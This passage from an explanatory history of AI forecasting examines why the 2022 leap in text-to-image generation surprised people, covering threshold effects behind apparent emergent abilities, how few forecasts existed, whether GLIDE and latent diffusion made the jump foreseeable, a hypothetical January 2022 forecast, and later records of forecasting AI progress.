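Suppose also that each attempt takes Anna a minute, and that she could find a decent photograph of a fox in ten minutes. The program saves her time only if it needs fewer than ten attempts on average, so *p* has to be above 10%. When *p* rises from 5.5% to 12.5%, she switches from ignoring the program to using it, though the pictures haven't changed dramatically. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this effect in general terms. If a hidden score, *z*, rises smoothly but an ability counts as present only when *z* exceeds a threshold, *τ*, the ability seems to appear suddenly.

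The early part of the improvement is also hard to notice. If Anna tries the program ten times when each attempt has a 2% chance of producing a usable image, the chance that she gets nothing usable is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. If the success rate then doubles to 4%, the chance is still about 66%. She would probably conclude both times that the program couldn't do the job, and she wouldn't know that it had improved.

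#### Evidence from other tests

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) examined abilities that larger language models seemed to acquire suddenly. In one large collection of tests, researchers had measured more than 92% of these abilities with one of two all-or-nothing scores. GPT-3, for instance, appeared to learn four-digit addition abruptly when a sum counted as right only if every digit was right. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong digits instead, the same answers showed steady improvement. With enough test questions, they also found that small models that had seemed to score zero were slightly better than chance. Someone testing an early image generator could likewise miss its occasional successes by making only a few pictures.

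Other researchers found the effect in small image generators. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained diffusion models to draw circles and triangles that were red or blue, and large or small. They left some combinations out of the training pictures, including small blue triangles. The model learned rough shapes and sizes early but kept drawing the missing combination in red. At around the 40th pass through the training pictures it learned to make the triangle blue, and so suddenly became able to draw the whole thing. If the model has a chance *p* of learning each of *n* skills in any one step, the chance that it has all of them after *t* steps is

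(1 − (1 − p)<sup>t</sup>)<sup>n</sup>

If a model has an independent 10% chance of learning each of five skills at every step, it has a 65% chance of having learned a given skill after ten steps, but only a 12% chance of having learned all five. After 20 steps, the chances are 88% and 52%.

Okawa and colleagues warn against applying such results directly to large models, and they studied how one model changes during training, not how systems improve from one year to the next. Some sudden changes also remain under a smoother score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports tipping points in performance on two sets of exam questions even when the score is the probability a model assigned to the right answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all.

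#### What happened in 2022

If the threshold explanation is right, quality should have improved smoothly while use rose sharply. Use did rise sharply, and Dayma attributed DALL-E mini's spread to its reaching a threshold of quality. That threshold was presumably lower for images used as jokes than for book covers.

GLIDE's new method had produced a real jump in quality, so the improvement was not so smooth. The threshold then made that jump matter more to users.

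Measured success rates are scarce. Conwell and Ullman found a rate of 22% for DALL-E 2. At that rate, a user who got four pictures would have a 63% chance that at least one matched the request, even if the request was odd. Nobody seems to have run the same test on the first DALL-E, so it is unclear how much the rate had risen.

### Few people were asked

Hardly anyone may have predicted the jump because hardly anyone was asked to forecast image generation. If so, there should be few forecasts of any kind from before April 2022, including sceptical ones, and we do find few. The hopeful remarks by Gurney, Gwern and ML Berkeley gave no dates, and neither did most of the doubts.

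The *State of AI Report* is a good place to look for a forecast that anticipated the jump, because it has made and graded predictions every year since 2018. Its page *The Calls We Got Right* counts 69 graded predictions, of which 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. None of the successes it describes is about generating images from text. The page leaves out the failures, so the report may still have made a prediction on the subject, but given its interest in the field, it would have had every reason to mention a correct one.

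This explains the thin record better than it explains the surprise. People who never considered the question had made no estimate that could be wrong. Their silence in 2021 is therefore poor evidence that they thought good pictures were unlikely, and "nobody predicted it" can be true even if many people would have given it a 40% chance if asked.

Asking for a forecast doesn't guarantee a useful answer either. McKinsey's 2017 estimates gave years, but whether they proved right depended on which of McKinsey's categories an image generator belonged in. It would have been better to ask about a result people could check, such as whether raters would choose a program's picture over a photograph with the same caption at least a third of the time. Imagen met that threshold in May 2022.

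### Was it foreseeable by December 2021?

The opposite view is that the leap could have been foreseen from published papers, and that the people it surprised in April 2022 had not read them. By the end of December 2021, the GLIDE paper had shown that such image quality was possible, and the latent diffusion paper had shown how to make such pictures with less computing power. Anyone with a browser could also already use a worse text-to-image program for free.

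The ratings support this, at least as far as realism is concerned, since GLIDE had already reached DALL-E 2's level.

But many of the people who missed it were professionals. Hertzmann worked in computer graphics, and Margaret Mitchell said most people working in the area had not seen diffusion coming. If "people who did not read the papers" includes many researchers in the same or neighbouring fields, the leap was foreseeable only to those who followed this particular work closely. Researchers also had a great many other papers to read, and GLIDE warns in its introduction that the model can have difficulty with complex prompts.

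Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that after a sudden change, researchers can often find some measure that had been improving smoothly all along. This may be hindsight bias, because nobody knew beforehand that it was the measure to watch. That is a good objection to the claim that the leap was obvious by mid-2021. At that time, human ratings suggested rapid progress while COCO scores suggested almost none, and a forecaster could reasonably have trusted either. The objection is weaker for January 2022, because GLIDE had done far better on both.

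The same document points out that developers often discover what a model can do only by releasing it and seeing how people use it. That fits OpenAI's experience with DALL-E 2. Someone reading the papers could have foreseen the pictures but would have found much less evidence of how many people would want them.

### A forecast for January 2022

Suppose a careful forecaster had sat down in January 2022 with everything published so far. The forecast might have looked like this:

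| By 31 December 2022 | Probability | Surprise when it happened |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory will have described a system that makes pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and raters will prefer them to GLIDE's | 85% | 0.2 bits |
| If so, anyone will be able to sign up for a system at least as good as GLIDE | 60% | 0.7 bits |
| If so, anyone will be able to download one | 50% | 1 bit |

The first probability is high because there were few obstacles. GLIDE already used one enlarging model, and adding another was an obvious next step. Training GLIDE had used no more computing than training DALL-E a year earlier, so OpenAI had room for a bigger attempt. Grace had also noticed that 14 out of 15 sharp changes in a trend's growth rate came with a jump, which suggests that one jump makes further fast progress more likely. Grace thought this needed checking, but it was a reason not to expect a return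 to the flat scores of early 2021. The remaining 15% allows for unexpected difficulties and for laboratories that kept their best work secret.

Public access was harder to predict. OpenAI had kept DALL-E private for a year and had then withheld GLIDE. But outsiders had been catching up quickly. Hogarth and Benaich reported that a university laboratory nearly matched the accuracy of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-folding program, within half a year and without detailed access to its method. They added that EleutherAI had released a language model with 6 billion parameters and was working on generative art.

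EleutherAI, a volunteer group, had already trained and given away a model larger than GLIDE, which had only about 5 billion parameters in total. This may have seemed less important at the time than it was, because EleutherAI's model was tiny beside the largest GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Anyone thinking about language models would have concluded that volunteers were far behind.

Multiplying the first two probabilities gives a 51% chance of public access to good pictures by the end of the year. This is almost identical to Anna's estimate in the example at the start of this history, and would have meant about 1 bit of surprise, compared with 4.3 for Ben and Carla. Including the download lowers the probability to about 26% and raises the surprise to 2 bits. Careful reading would have removed most of the surprise about the technology, but left a good deal of surprise about the release.

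Hindsight bias can also affect probabilities chosen after the event, even if they rest only on facts that were in print at the time. Another careful reader might have put the probability of public access at 30% or 70%, which would mean 1.7 or 0.5 bits of surprise. An estimate of 5% would be much harder to justify from the same papers.

### Have forecasters improved?

Forecasters now make numerical forecasts of AI progress far more often, with mixed results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for the end-of-2025 score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was 20 points too low.

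Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that the public and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting world events) had underestimated progress the most. Experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but AI reached 94% by September. One reason was that Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between an old, slow trend and a new, faster one that might not last. Anyone looking at the COCO scores in January 2022 faced much the same choice between trends.
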